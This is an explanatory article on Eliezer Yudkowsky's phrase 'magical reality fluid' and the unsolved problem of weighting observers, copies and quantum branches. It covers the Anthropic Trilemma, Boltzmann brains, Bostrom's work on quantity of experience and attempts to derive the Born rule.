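# "Magical reality fluid": Yudkowsky's name for the unexplained measure over observers

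## What the phrase means and how its use spread

"Magical reality fluid" is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for something he could not explain. Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, had in mind cases where many copies or versions of one person exist, such as several runs of the same mind on different computers, or the same experimenter in different branches of a quantum universe. The versions go on to see different things, and the fluid is whatever determines how strongly the person should expect to see each of them. The more serious term is *measure*, a weight given to observers, branches or worlds for how much each counts in expectations about what one will see. The silliness of Yudkowsky's name is a reminder that nobody has explained what this weight is. Much of the discussion took place in essays and long comment threads on LessWrong, the internet forum he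 founded.

*The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009) gives the simplest case, which needs no exotic physics. Yudkowsky imagines a conscious computer program that someone stops, copies and restarts in two places. One copy will wake to see red and the other green. Before the copying, it seems right to expect red or green with equal probability, which is the result of counting copies. (The literature often calls this expectation of having one future experience rather than another *anticipation*.) Yudkowsky then asks whether a program that runs redundantly on three processors has three times the weight of a program that runs on one. The copies notice no difference either way, but if it does, running the red-seeing copy on three processors raises the chance of red from one half to three quarters, and if it does not, the chance stays at one half.

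### Where weights come in

Quantum mechanics raises the same question about the actual world. Physicists describe a system by amplitudes, which are complex numbers attached to its possible outcomes. Suppose a measurement has two outcomes, whose amplitudes have sizes 0.6 and 0.8. Under the *Born rule*, the probabilities are the squares of these sizes, 0.36 and 0.64. According to the *many-worlds* interpretation, both outcomes happen: the world branches, and one version of the experimenter sees each result. Simply counting the versions suggests even odds, but experimenters who repeat the measurement many times see the two outcomes about 36% and 64% of the time. A believer in many worlds therefore has to say that the branches differ in weight and explain what that weight measures.

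In *The Zen Anti-Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson is not much troubled by the squares. He regards quantum mechanics as probability theory generalized to complex numbers, and argues that the rest of the theory already singles out the sum of squares as special before anyone mentions probability. That may well explain why the weights are squares rather than, say, cubes. It doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's difficulty, because one can accept the squares and still wonder what the number 0.64 describes about a branch, given that both experimenters exist.

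Many worlds is one way to get a *big world*, a universe or multiverse so large that every possible observer exists somewhere in it. An ordinary universe would be another, if it were infinite and varied enough. If you roll a die in a big world, each of the six results is seen by someone with exactly your memories, even if the die is loaded. Asking "Will someone like me see a six?" is therefore useless, because the answer is always yes. Science in general has the same problem. A theory normally gains support by predicting an observation that might not have happened, but in a big world every observation happens to somebody. Experiments can therefore distinguish between theories only if some of those observers count for more than others.

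*Boltzmann brains* make the trouble acute. Yudkowsky explains them in *Forcing Anthropics*, a post of early September 2009. The nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that the universe at large is disordered and that our orderly part of it is a chance fluctuation, of a sort that must turn up if one waits long enough. But small fluctuations are exponentially more likely than large ones. A few particles that fall together into a brain, complete with false memories, and last for a single thought should be enormously more common than a whole region of stars and planets. Most such brains would not even have a tidy hallucination. Their visual field would look more like static on a television screen than like words on a page. If Boltzmann was right, then, an experience as orderly as reading this sentence belongs to a vanishingly small fraction of all experiences, and Yudkowsky takes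 that as strong evidence that Boltzmann was wrong. (Whether real physics would produce such brains is a separate dispute. A comment on *A relatively brief explanation of Boltzmann brains*, a post online by May 2026, refers readers to a 2014 paper by Boddy, Carroll and Pollack for the standard argument that even an empty, eternally expanding space might not fluctuate in the required way.)

Yudkowsky used a thought experiment to show how much this inference depends on weights. Someone looks up a binary digit of pi that you do not know. If it is 1, a billion copies of you wake in green rooms and one in a red room. If it is 0, one copy wakes in a green room and a billion in red rooms. You wake in a red room. What is now the probability that the digit is 1?

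One answer is a billion to one against. The other is that it remains 50%, because a version of you in a red room exists whichever digit it was, and you are that version. The second answer appeals to people who distrust talk of "how many of me" there are, but anyone who gives it can no longer use the argument against Boltzmann. An orderly experience like yours exists somewhere even if chance produces nearly all brains, and if rarity isn't evidence in the red room, it isn't evidence here either. Such a person should always expect the world to dissolve into chaos in the next instant, however many instants have passed safely. Yudkowsky could not accept this, yet he ended the same post by promising to argue the next day that 50% was the correct answer about the digit. He was relying on measure to answer Boltzmann while rejecting it for the digit, and he said plainly that he was confused.

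A commenter under the post proposed a different solution, arguing that a good theory must be short to state and must also compress the observations we actually have. The hypothesis of a random generator of all experiences is short, but it does nothing to compress those observations. Another commenter would refuse to accept the Boltzmann hypothesis whatever its probability, since a brain that cannot trust its memories cannot estimate probabilities or plan anything. This is a reason not to act on the hypothesis, but hardly a reason to think it false.

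Comparing people with Boltzmann brains also requires a unit. Because a person may live for seventy years while a Boltzmann brain may last for only one thought, many writers count *observer-moments* instead of observers. An observer-moment is one observer's experience during a brief stretch of time. If the stretch is 25 milliseconds, a seventy-year life contains about 88 billion observer-moments, and the Boltzmann brain contains one. Counting this way shifts the odds considerably toward ordinary people, but Boltzmann brains would still have most of the observer-moments in a universe that produced enough of them.

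Whole theories can be given weights too. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity because a one-line program prints them, while the record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. A common rule gives each hypothesis a prior probability, meaning its probability before any evidence comes in, of 2 to the power of minus its complexity. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a post of May 2013, Yudkowsky uses the example of a 20-bit hypothesis. Its prior is 2⁻²⁰, or one in 1,048,576, so evidence that is 1,048,576 times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false brings the odds to about even. He adds that such strong evidence is easy to get: someone who flips a coin twenty times and writes down the sequence now believes something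 to which they would have given a probability of about one in a million a minute earlier. The rule also favors Maxwell's equations over Thor as an explanation of lightning, because a program that simulates Thor's whole mind would be far longer than one that simulates the equations, even though Thor sounds simpler in English.

In that use, the number 2⁻²⁰ is a degree of belief and implies nothing about how real anything is. *Pascal's Muggle* goes further and speculates that the same number could stand for a universe's share of realness. Yudkowsky explains his vocabulary at this point in the post.

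### A name chosen to be wrong

Yudkowsky explains the term in a single parenthesis. He writes that it marks an area of philosophy where he feels quite confused, and that he uses "blatantly wrong terminology" there so that he will not mistake his reasoning about the confusion for a solution to it. The parenthesis begins "As always", so he already regarded this as a habit by May 2013.

The precaution makes sense because "measure" has an exact meaning in mathematics, where it covers length, area and probability. Someone who says that a branch has measure 0.64 sounds as though they have explained something, when they may only have restated how strongly they expect to find themselves in it. "Magical reality fluid" is too obviously a placeholder to give that impression for long.

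The phrase is a joke, but the word "fluid" implies a substantial claim, that the total measure stays the same when it is divided, as a fluid keeps its volume when someone pours it from one glass into two. *Pascal's Muggle* describes quantum amplitude this way, as flowing between configurations and dividing the realness among worlds while preserving the total. The claim is much better supported for quantum branches than for programs on a computer, where anyone with money can add processors. Readers who take "magical" as a disclaimer for the whole phrase may accept the claim without examining it.

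### How the wording developed

The problem is older than these terms. A commenter on *The Anthropic Trilemma* recalled sending a "copying related probability question" to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists, in September 1997, and remembered that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both took part in the discussion.

The earliest known use of "reality-fluid" is near the end of *Forcing Anthropics*, where Yudkowsky admits that he does not know how some universes and experiences could be quantitatively more real than others, or have "more reality-fluid, as 'twere". The word "magical" is missing, but "as 'twere" also marks the term as a placeholder. An earlier use may well exist in a comment thread or mailing list.

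*The Anthropic Trilemma* followed on 27 September 2009. It does not contain the phrase, although people now often associate the two. The essay describes a person who arranges to be copied a trillion times on winning a lottery, and it refers to what the copying might increase as "measure", "amount of experience" and "weight of experience". Yudkowsky puts each of these terms in quotation marks at least once, which suggests that he was no happier with the technical term, "measure", than with the everyday ones.

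Other people soon took up the image. On 16 February 2011 a LessWrong post appeared under the title *A simple-minded theory of "observer fluid"*. In a comment thread under another post of that month, someone worked out the odds in a copying experiment on the assumption that each observer has a fixed amount of "reality fluid", which splits equally when copies are made and disappears when copies die. The calculation gave one third, the same as a plain count of observer-moments, and the writer allowed that both methods might be wrong. Elsewhere in the thread the term served as a reproach. When one participant proposed to explain what we observe by a universal prior, the reply was to ask whether this "measure" was not just reality-fluid by another name, "which is a well-known antipattern". (An antipattern, in programmers' slang, is a popular solution that makes matters worse.)

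Judging by the dated posts, the full phrase first appeared at the end of 2012. On 29 November Yudkowsky published *Causal Universes*, in which he asked whether people in a simulated history would be real if a computer found that history by brute search instead of running it forward in time. The phrase is not in the essay, but in the discussion beneath it he restated the question as whether the simulated universe gains any "magical reality-fluid" from ours. He then used "magical-reality-fluid" in an essay itself, *Mixed Reference*, on 5 December, as another name for a fundamental degree of realness that the Born rule seems to require. He also wrote there that puzzles about copied people center on a mysterious degree of realness. Using one name for both problems encourages readers to expect one answer, though quantum branches and duplicated programs might have nothing in common except that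 both confuse us. Yudkowsky did not claim to have the answer. He conceded in a comment that his model at the time still had magical reality-fluid in it and that the fluid might never reduce to anything else.

### From joke to synonym

In 2013 a LessWrong commenter correctly explained that Yudkowsky had chosen the expression to remind himself of his confusion, but wrongly guessed that he was probably the only person who used it. The commenter was replying to someone who had just said that nobody present was an expert on how real the different parts of a quantum state are, "which is why we're using terms like 'reality fluid'".

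This exchange bears on whether the warning survived without the word "magical". In the dated record, the short form comes first. "Reality-fluid" appears in 2009, three years before "magical-reality-fluid" appears in the body of an essay. The early users of the short form used it knowingly. One hedged it, one used it as a term of abuse, and one offered it as an admission of ignorance.

As the phrase became familiar, its warning faded for some users but not others. One forum user puts "magic reality fluid" in brackets after "anthropic measure", as if to define it. Another writes of an infinite mathematical multiverse "distributing reality-fluid according to simplicity", with no sign of joking. A third, who learned the phrase from a friend in mathematical physics, remembers exactly why it is silly but has changed its meaning to whatever is "wiggling" in Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation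 of quantum mechanics. That is closer to the amplitude itself than to the weight that an observer gets from it.

Yudkowsky's fiction probably helped make the word ordinary. *Project Lawful*, also known as *planecrash*, is a very long collaborative story set in the world of the role-playing game *Pathfinder*. According to TV Tropes, a fan encyclopedia of storytelling, its main authors are Yudkowsky, under the pseudonym Iarwain, and a writer called Lintamande. One reader reports that many worlds and "realityfluid", now a single word, come up often in the story, and admits to not understanding much of this material. Characters in a story can talk about realityfluid as a familiar fact, so a reader who first meets the word there has no particular reason to question it.

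The argument that produced the word in 2009 no longer depends on it. *Boltzmann brains like doomsday require no explaining*, a reply to a more recent post by Yudkowsky, quotes him as holding that the sight of ordered letters on a screen is "overwhelming anthropic evidence" against any physics in which most brains are Boltzmann brains. The discussion includes a simple test, which is to wait fifteen seconds and see whether your experience falls apart. It does not, and repeating the test gives the same result. The objection is that a Boltzmann brain could have come into existence a moment ago with a false memory of having passed. Answering it would require saying how much of the total weight of brains with that memory belongs to brains that really waited.

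## Copied and simulated people: how much does each one count?

In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Yudkowsky uses the uncertainty about copies to devise a scheme for winning a lottery. You are a conscious computer program with one ticket, and the odds against it are a billion to one. The draw depends on a quantum event, so under the many-worlds interpretation every ticket wins in some branch. Just before the draw, you give the computer instructions and suspend yourself. If the ticket loses, the computer wakes you. If it wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of you and wakes them for ten seconds, long enough for each to see "You won!" on a screen. It then suspends the copies, merges them into one program and runs it.

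To merge two programs, the computer compares them bit by bit. It copies each bit that matches and deletes everything if any bit differs. Copies that have seen exactly the same things match in every bit. The result depends equally on both originals, because changing any bit of either one would have caused it to be deleted. It would therefore be arbitrary to say that only one of them survived.

The losing branches have a total weight of almost exactly 1, and the winning branch has a weight of one billionth. If every copy counts as much as an original, a trillion copies raise the winning branch's weight to 1,000. You should then expect to wake as a winner with a probability of 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. After the copies merge, the winning branch contains one program again and its weight returns to one billionth. Yet the winners feel nothing when they merge, and none of them sees the result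 on the screen change.

### The five horns

Yudkowsky lists five responses, or horns, and none of them satisfied him. You could accept that the trick works. Anyone who sees the winning screen will still have won ten seconds later, so the 99.9% still applies then, and briefly using extra processors has made you rich. He calls this having "anthropic psychic powers" (anthropic reasoning draws conclusions from the fact that one is an observer of a certain kind). Commenters noted that the same procedure could also make a friend win, guess an encryption key or drop a meteor on an enemy. Another commenter pointed out that you could skip the merge and spend the winnings on computers to keep the extra copies running forever.

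Nobody else could ever detect such a power. Your friends would see you lose in all but a billionth of the branches, and if they tried the trick themselves, you would nearly always hear that they had failed. The theory predicts these reports, so they don't refute it. But people could never share evidence for the power, which is a good reason to be suspicious of it.

When Yudkowsky put the problem to Nick Bostrom, Bostrom suggested that you should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. Both answers match the count of copies at the time. Together they break the law of total probability, which says:

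P(win at 15 s) = P(win at 15 s | win at 5 s) × P(win at 5 s) + P(win at 15 s | loss at 5 s) × P(loss at 5 s)

No one switches between winning and losing, so the right-hand side is 1 × 0.999 + 0 × 0.001, or 0.999. Under Bostrom's suggestion, the left-hand side is one billionth. *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I*, a 2011 LessWrong post, mentions a money pump that works against anyone who bets on expectations like these.

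One could instead deny that anybody has a personal future. In five seconds there will be an Eliezer Yudkowsky and a Britney Spears, and on this view it is meaningless to ask which of them the present Yudkowsky will become. There would be facts about how many people see the winning screen, but no fact about your chance of being one of them. Yudkowsky thought this made selfishness incoherent. He did not believe that a truly selfish person could jump off a cliff, confident that somebody else would hit the ground.

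Several commenters accepted this horn but denied that it had the bad consequence he claimed. They said a selfish person can care especially about whoever will have their memories and character. A case from the same thread challenges this view. Someone copies you. One copy wakes in a red room and will suffer fifty years of torture, while the other wakes in a green room and will get a speck of dust in the eye. Nothing happens for the first ten minutes. The copy in the green room would surely be relieved, but both future people resemble it almost equally, so selfishness based on resemblance gives it little reason for relief. Defenders can call the relief a leftover instinct, though that concedes a good deal.

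Yudkowsky replied that what we see does not seem to depend on whom we care about. If you resolved to count only the versions of yourself who see heads, and then flipped a quantum coin a hundred times, the versions who saw only heads would have about one part in 10³⁰ of the total weight. He expected that your resolution would not change what you saw. One can still insist that the other versions were never "you", but experimenters would go on seeing quantum outcomes in the same proportions whatever anyone cared about.

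Another option is to deny that a trillion identical copies weigh more than one. The winning branch's weight then never rises above a billionth. But in a big world, this brings back the problem of Boltzmann brains, because every possible experience counts exactly once, however many brains have it.

Denying weight to identical copies may not stop the trick either. Each of the trillion winners could see a slightly different scene, such as one with a different number in the corner of the screen. They would then be a trillion different people, and a rule about identical copies would not apply to them. Before the merge, each would forget its number. The programs would become identical again, so the bit-by-bit comparison would find no disagreement and the trick would still give the person psychic powers. Yudkowsky called the problem a trilemma despite its five horns because he wasn't sure that denying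 weight to copies changed anything.

Yudkowsky's remaining option is more an observation than a solution. If ordinary quantum branching splits the winning branch into a trillion equal parts, each has a measure of 10⁻²¹, and the winners' total measure is still 10¹² × 10⁻²¹ = 10⁻⁹. Recombining the branches, which a large quantum computer could do in theory, also preserves the total. So the only kind of splitting that anyone has experienced behaves in a way that rules out psychic powers. Yudkowsky found this remarkable, but he could not see how similar rules could apply to processors, since their number can rise or fall and an owner can move them from one mind to another.

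A commenter applied the quantum sum to the copies, gave each a probability of 10⁻²¹, and concluded that there was no problem. The sum is correct if copying divides a person's weight, but that is in dispute. Under that rule, the same programs on the same processors can have different weights depending on the order of copying. Suppose a computer copies a program once, and then copies one of the two again. The three programs have weights of a half, a quarter and a quarter. If the computer had made all three at once, each would have a third. A quantum branch's amplitude is part of its present physical state, but a processor has nothing comparable.

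### When copies count as one

Yudkowsky was most interested in a reply to *The Anthropic Trilemma* from a commenter, Silas Barta, who proposed that copies which share information should count once. The trillion winners have the same memories and inputs, so a computer running the whole universe could store one of them and need no further data for the rest. A duplicate that arises by chance in a distant galaxy would count separately, because nothing connects it to you. Yudkowsky restated the idea as counting only copies with separate causes. He thought it was progress, since real people would then outweigh Boltzmann brains, and copying yourself on a computer would gain you nothing. But he also asked about processes that separate, register different tiny details, and then merge by forgetting them. Barta did not know the answer and was still working through the formalism.

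Barta also offered a simpler calculation, which first assigns probabilities to the quantum branches you might be in, and then to the copies you might be within each branch. The winning branch gets a billionth, so the chance of a win stays at a billionth throughout. This avoids the paradox only by considering branches before copies, and it does not explain why branches should come first.

Participants in the thread also argued at length over how different two copies must be to count as two. One thought that a single bit was enough. In this participant's example, the bit records which copy you are, and you have already resolved to become a Sufi if it is 0 and a Mennonite if it is 1. The participant argued that two people with such different lives ahead of them can't be one person, and that the first difference is the only place to draw the line that isn't arbitrary. The other participant replied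 that if later processing discarded the bit before it had any effect, the two would be functionally identical again. If so, whether there are two people now may depend on what happens later.

*Are you more real if you're really forgetful*, a later LessWrong post, applies the forgetting argument to everyday life. Suppose two quantum branches differ by one photon in your room. The post suggests that you exist in both as long as the photon makes no difference to anything you perceive. In one branch the photon then reaches your eye and you see a tiny red flash, which splits you into two versions. If you later forget the flash so completely that no trace of it will ever affect you, the versions merge. The post tentatively accepts this, along with the consequence that you can increase your "reality-fluid" by giving yourself amnesia, though a footnote advises against trying it. It also raises the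 possibility that someone who isn't thinking about the number of countries in the world exists both in branches with 195 and in similar ones with 194, and splits only when they start to search their memory.

A critic of the post imagined a hundred copies of you in separate cells, one of which a guard will shoot tomorrow. The guard tells the victim, who has the memory of the warning erased. The victim could now supposedly be any of the hundred, with a 99% chance of living, but the guard still shoots the victim the next day. The post's author agreed that amnesia does not help. If you are all hundred prisoners at once, you lose a hundredth of your measure whether or not one of them forgets. If each prisoner is a separate person, forgetting does not give the victim any chance of being one of the others.

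That answer also weakens the claim about reality-fluid. The version who never saw the flash already existed and had its own weight. When the other version forgets the flash, "you" comes to refer to both of them, but their combined weight is the same as before, so the amnesia hasn't made anything more real.

Mitra (2009) made an earlier and stronger claim for forgetting in *Changing the past by forgetting*, arguing that under many worlds, a person can end up in a different sector of the multiverse by erasing a memory. *Magic by forgetting* applies a similar idea to a disease. In the discussion of it, a commenter objected that mixing together the people who forget cannot change the proportion who are ill. If a thousand of a million versions of you have the disease and all million forget, a thousand will still have it. If only the sick thousand forget, they can only change places with one another.

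This seems right, but it doesn't settle the lottery case. The claim was that if winning led to a trillion copies of you, each different for ten seconds, you should expect to win, even though copying adds no winning branches. A fixed proportion of winning branches rules that out only if copying and merging preserve the total weight of the people involved.

### Does merging kill?

Some commenters thought the problem lay in the merge. If a trillion people go in and one comes out, they argued, then all but one have died, or each has contributed only a trillionth of themselves to the survivor. On this view, both of Bostrom's answers are correct. A person looking at the winning screen has a one in a trillion chance of surviving the merge, so they should not be certain of still being a winner ten seconds later. Before the draw, the probability of waking as a winner and surviving is about 10⁻¹²,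 and the probability of waking as a loser is about 10⁻³. If you are alive after fifteen seconds, the chance that you have won is the ratio of the two, or one in a billion. The law of total probability still holds, because the missing 99.9% is the probability that you are dead.

One participant accepted that the trilemma disappears if nobody can merge programs without killing people. But it is hard to say who dies in Yudkowsky's version of the merge, because it treats the winners alike and, as another commenter noted, each has an unbroken line of causes leading to the person who spends the money. Another objection was that merging might resemble trimming a badly designed computer. If its wires and transistors are thicker than necessary, an engineer could remove half the atoms without disturbing the program, and it would be strange to call that a death. Whether it is one depends on how many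 people, or how much of a person, the thick computer originally held.

### A computer made of twice as much material

In November 2013 someone asked Yudkowsky whether his views had changed since the essay. He answered that he was slowly coming to suspect, but was not yet convinced, that a computer made of twice as much material has twice as much person inside it.

His reason is a thought experiment in which someone slices a flat computer into two thinner ones, each running the same program. (The essay mentions the fictional Ebborians, whose flat brains divide this way.) If the two thin computers hold two people's worth of experience, the extra person should have appeared at some moment during the slicing, but Yudkowsky could find no exact point when the halves became separate causal processes. This suggests that the thick computer already held twice as much person as each thin one, and the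 slicing only divided it. He also liked the resemblance to the Born rule, under which splitting preserves the total.

He did not present this as a change to the trilemma itself. The same problem arises if the computer runs a single winner for ten seconds on a trillion times as much material, instead of running a trillion copies.

A commenter objected that a person's mind contains no "realness counter", so a person on the thick computer would think and say exactly the same things as one on the thin computer. The commenter thought Yudkowsky's suspicion conflicted with his own principle against "zombies", imaginary people who talk just as we do about their experience but have none, and preferred to count identical copies as one until they diverge. Someone else asked why the commenter stopped at one. An abstract computation does not register whether any machine is running it, so by the same argument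 one copy should count the same as none. That would make it even harder to explain why we observe an orderly world. The objection therefore seems to prove too much, although it does show that no one could test Yudkowsky's suspicion by asking the person on the computer.

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) had already worked through a similar case and reached a different answer. He first argues for Duplication, the view that two brains in identical states have two experiences, over Unification, the view that they share one. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would do no harm. And in an infinite universe, every possible brain state probably exists somewhere already, so nobody could cause any pain at all. Unification would also undermine science. If the radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, then under Duplication far more observers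 measure 2.7 than 3.1. Under Unification, each exact experience of reading either number exists just once, so the readings are not evidence of the temperature.

These are strong reasons to count copies separately, at least if we are counting experiences. They do not settle the lottery question, because Bostrom sets aside personal identity, and a theory of how many experiences exist does not determine which of them you should expect to have.

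He then describes a computer made of copper wires, with an imaginary plane running lengthwise through each wire and no current crossing it. Because the plane is imaginary, there is still one computer and one mind. Next he replaces the plane with a thin sheet of insulation, and finally he moves the two halves far apart. Bostrom argues that the second mind appears when the insulation is added. Before that, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, current would have flowed around the obstacle through the lower half. Afterward, current can no longer pass between the halves, and with different inputs they would compute different things. The number of minds therefore depends on what the parts would do in other circumstances, even if those circumstances never arise. On this account, the thick computer holds one person, however much copper it contains.

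Yudkowsky's problem of exactly when one mind becomes two returns if the insulation is imperfect. Bostrom models imperfect insulation as a device that lets each signal across with some probability. At a probability of 1 there is one mind and at 0 there are two, and he thinks it implausible that one mind becomes two at some precise value in between. He concludes that experience can come in fractional amounts, such as 0.85 of a mind on a single unreliable computer. The person would notice nothing, and a pain would feel just as bad, but there would be less of it, only in the sense that there is less pain when one person suffers than when two do.

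The amount of experience could grow smoothly from one person's worth to two as the insulation improves, so the lack of an exact splitting point does not establish that the thick computer contained two people's worth from the start. On Bostrom's account, splitting a computer creates additional experience, so anyone who treats quantity of experience as the guide to anticipation can run the lottery trick again. If Yudkowsky's suspicion is right, the total stays the same when a computer splits, but how much someone exists depends on the thickness of a wire.

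### Histories that nobody ran

Both of these cases assume that running a program is enough to give the person inside it some weight. *Causal Universes* asks what counts as running one. Yudkowsky begins with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change at each tick according to how many of their neighbors are alive. Normally a computer works out each tick from the one before. He adds a time-travel rule, under which one cell on the second tick takes its state from the same cell on the third. The third tick also depends on the second, so neither can be calculated first. The rules also don't determine the outcome, because the same start allows one consistent history in which the time-traveling cell is alive and another in which it is dead.

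A computer can still find the permitted histories by listing every candidate and discarding those that break the rules. A whole history of a four-by-four grid over three ticks takes 48 bits, so there are 2⁴⁸ candidates, about 281 trillion, which a cluster of ordinary processors could check. An absurdly large computer could do the same for a grid large enough for people to evolve on it, writing out every possible history and putting a 1 beside those that obey the time-travel rules and a 0 beside the rest. Some of the histories marked with a 1 would describe people who remember traveling in time. Would those people have had real experiences?

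Yudkowsky says he doesn't know. He presumes that if a computer ran a grid forward in the usual way, the people on it would be as real as we would be if our own universe were a computation. Merely listing the strings should not create anyone, unless every lawless jumble of events is real too. The marked histories are an intermediate case. The computer that marks them works by ordinary cause and effect, but within the histories no complete chain of causes leads from past to future. One reason to think the people in them are real is that the computer checks a history by applying the rule to each cell and its neighbors, which is much the same work as running it. But the computer also does some of that work on the histories it rejects, and a 1 beside a string seems a very small thing to determine whether the people in that history exist.

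Yudkowsky did see a hint in our own universe. As far as we can tell, it has no time loops, and each event follows from earlier events nearby. Such universes appear to be a tiny minority of those that consistent logical rules could describe. If every describable universe were real and had people in it, it would be surprising to find ourselves in that minority. Perhaps, then, only universes made of causes and effects can be real, or only they can contain conscious beings. Yudkowsky offers this cautiously, and he would not give time loops a probability of exactly zero. Someone who had insisted that reality must be a finite diagram of separate causes would have ruled out modern physics, with its continuous space.

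The hint also depends on how much weight each universe has, which is what it might help to explain. Causal universes are rare, but finding ourselves in one is surprising only if the others have comparable or greater weight. If universes with simple laws had far more weight than the rest, we could expect to find ourselves in an orderly, causal one even if every describable universe were real.

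## Quantum branches and a multiverse with a fixed total of realness

In *Mixed Reference*, published six days after *Causal Universes*, Yudkowsky considers the simplest account of where such weights come from. Perhaps the Born rule is a basic law, not derived from anything deeper, that gives each quantum branch its degree of realness. He explains why he was unwilling to stop at that explanation.

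The essay begins with a pile of two apples and a pile of three on a table, and the statement that the product of the two numbers is six. The truth of this statement depends on both the physical apples and the rules of arithmetic. Physics alone isn't enough, because the table holds only five apples and no group of six. Mathematics alone isn't enough either, because eating an apple would make the statement false. Yudkowsky's thesis is that every meaningful statement will eventually turn out to combine physics and logic in some such way.

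Statements like "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have" are hard to account for at first, because they seem to describe another history that our universe doesn't contain. Theorists of causation eventually defined a procedure for evaluating them. You take a causal model of the actual world, change one event in it and recompute what follows. The other history is then the result of a calculation, like the six.

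The Schrödinger equation determines how amplitudes change, and logic determines what follows from the equation, but neither contains a quantity for how real a branch is. A law of realness would therefore be a third ingredient. Yudkowsky asked whether such a law could just as easily have raised the size of the amplitude to the power 1.99999 instead of 2. He concluded that the reduction was unfinished.

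The exponent is less arbitrary than his question suggests. Suppose a branch whose amplitude has size 0.8 splits into two equal branches. Quantum mechanics gives each an amplitude of size 0.8/√2, or about 0.566. The squares add up to 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64, the same as before the split. If weight were simply the size of the amplitude, it would rise from 0.8 to about 1.13. In general, splitting a branch into *n* equal parts multiplies its weight by *n* to the power 1 − *p*/2, where *p* is the exponent, so only *p* = 2 leaves the weight unchanged. With an exponent of 1.99999, doubling a branch's weight would take about 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ parts, but people could still in principle make an outcome more likely by splitting its branch afterward, as in the lottery trick. Requiring splitting to conserve weight fixes the exponent at 2, but it doesn't explain why a branch's weight should affect what anyone expects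 to see.

Yudkowsky did not think he could drop the third ingredient. Without it, the problem of Boltzmann brains comes back, because nothing makes the lawful copies of you more common than the brains. He had seen no account that avoided this result using only physics and logic. He compared the case to free will, where simple theories contain physics, logic and a third thing called "choices". Deleting the choices makes people look like slaves to physics, which he also thought wrong. He thought the right approach was to explain what choices are.

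A commenter on the essay asked, "Why two?" Yudkowsky replied that one ingredient might eventually be enough, if logic reduces to physics or physics to mathematics. He argued against a third because physics and logic are both "crisp" and no proposed third ingredient had been crisp. Someone suggested that making the third one crisp might be easier than reducing it to the others. Another reader objected that everything in the essay was equally consistent with experiences being a third basic ingredient. A more sympathetic reader proposed treating "no more than two" as an empirical hypothesis, which seems the fairest reading because the thesis is supported mainly by its past successes.

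In the comments, Yudkowsky gave about a 50% chance that the whole project would succeed, and he counted an irreducible reality fluid as a failure. For anthropic questions and the fluid in particular, he gave a 95% chance that the reduction would work. Together, the figures imply that the fluid accounts for at most five of the roughly fifty percentage points of possible failure, so he was evidently more worried about problems that nobody had yet noticed. The 95% is striking given how confused he said he was. He had no sketch of a solution and based his estimate on how often other mysteries had been solved.

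### Consciousness under another name?

A complete theory of which physical systems are conscious would still not explain the weights of quantum branches. The experimenter in the branch of weight 0.36 and the one in the branch of weight 0.64 are presumably both conscious, and equally vividly. One critic suspected that Yudkowsky was asking about consciousness without admitting it. That suspicion is more plausible for *Causal Universes*, where he asked whether people in a history found by brute search would have real experiences, and it is hard to see what the fluid adds to that question.

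Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, makes a related criticism of anthropic reasoning in general, though he does not discuss Yudkowsky. He objects to the rule that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all observers of some class. Suppose three people receive emeralds in one century and 5,000 receive them in a later one. If you have an emerald but don't know the date, the rule gives a probability of 5,000/5,003 that you live in the later century. Burock replaces the people with green balls and gets the same probability for a ball of unknown origin. In his view, observers add nothing to the problem, and both puzzles are hard because nobody has said how the person or the ball was selected.

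Burock then poses a dilemma. If observers have something irreducibly first-personal about them, physical theory has no way to identify and count them. If they are ordinary physical systems, ordinary statistics can deal with them and anthropic reasoning is unnecessary. He illustrates the second possibility with a robot lost in a library. It finds a map marked "You are here", updates the variable that stores its location, and leaves. Burock accuses anthropic reasoners of switching between the two conceptions, which is the implicit dualism his subtitle refers to. He says they treat observers as special when they justify the method and as countable objects when they calculate.

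Yudkowsky hoped to explain observers in physical terms and regarded any third ingredient as a defect, so the label fits him poorly. But Burock is too quick to say that ordinary statistics would then suffice. In his example, someone spots a random wolf and wants to estimate the size of its pack. A pack of ten has twice as many wolves to spot as a pack of five, so the estimate has to give it twice the weight. Burock notes that the correct weighting depends on the sampling procedure, but nobody samples quantum branches. If robots with cameras replaced both experimenters, we would still need a reason to expect the frequencies in a robot's log to be near 36% and 64%. The problem remains without conscious observers, which supports Burock, but ordinary statistics doesn't supply the missing weights.

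### Attempts to derive the Born rule

A finished reduction would derive the weights of quantum branches from the rest of the theory. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) distinguishes two problems. The incoherence problem is that every outcome of an experiment seems to have probability 1, since all of them occur. The quantitative problem is to justify the particular probabilities given by the Born rule.

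The physicist David Deutsch proposed a derivation from rational choice in 1999, and the philosopher David Wallace developed it. They consider someone who knows that an action will have different results in different branches. If this person's preferences satisfy certain principles of rationality, they argue, the person must weigh the branches by the squares of their amplitudes. Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, start from ignorance instead. After a measurement but before anyone looks at the result, each version of the experimenter is uncertain which branch they are in. Sebens and Carroll argue that a rational person's confidence in each possibility should follow the Born rule. ("Everettian" refers to Hugh Everett, who proposed the many-worlds interpretation in the 1950s.)

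Such derivations usually start with branches of equal amplitude, where symmetry suggests equal odds, and then turn unequal cases into equal ones. For example, two branches might have amplitudes of sizes 0.6 and 0.8. If a process in the surroundings splits the first into nine equal parts and the second into sixteen, all twenty-five parts have amplitudes of size 0.2. Giving each part equal odds then gives the first branch a probability of 9/25, or 36%, and the second 16/25, or 64%.

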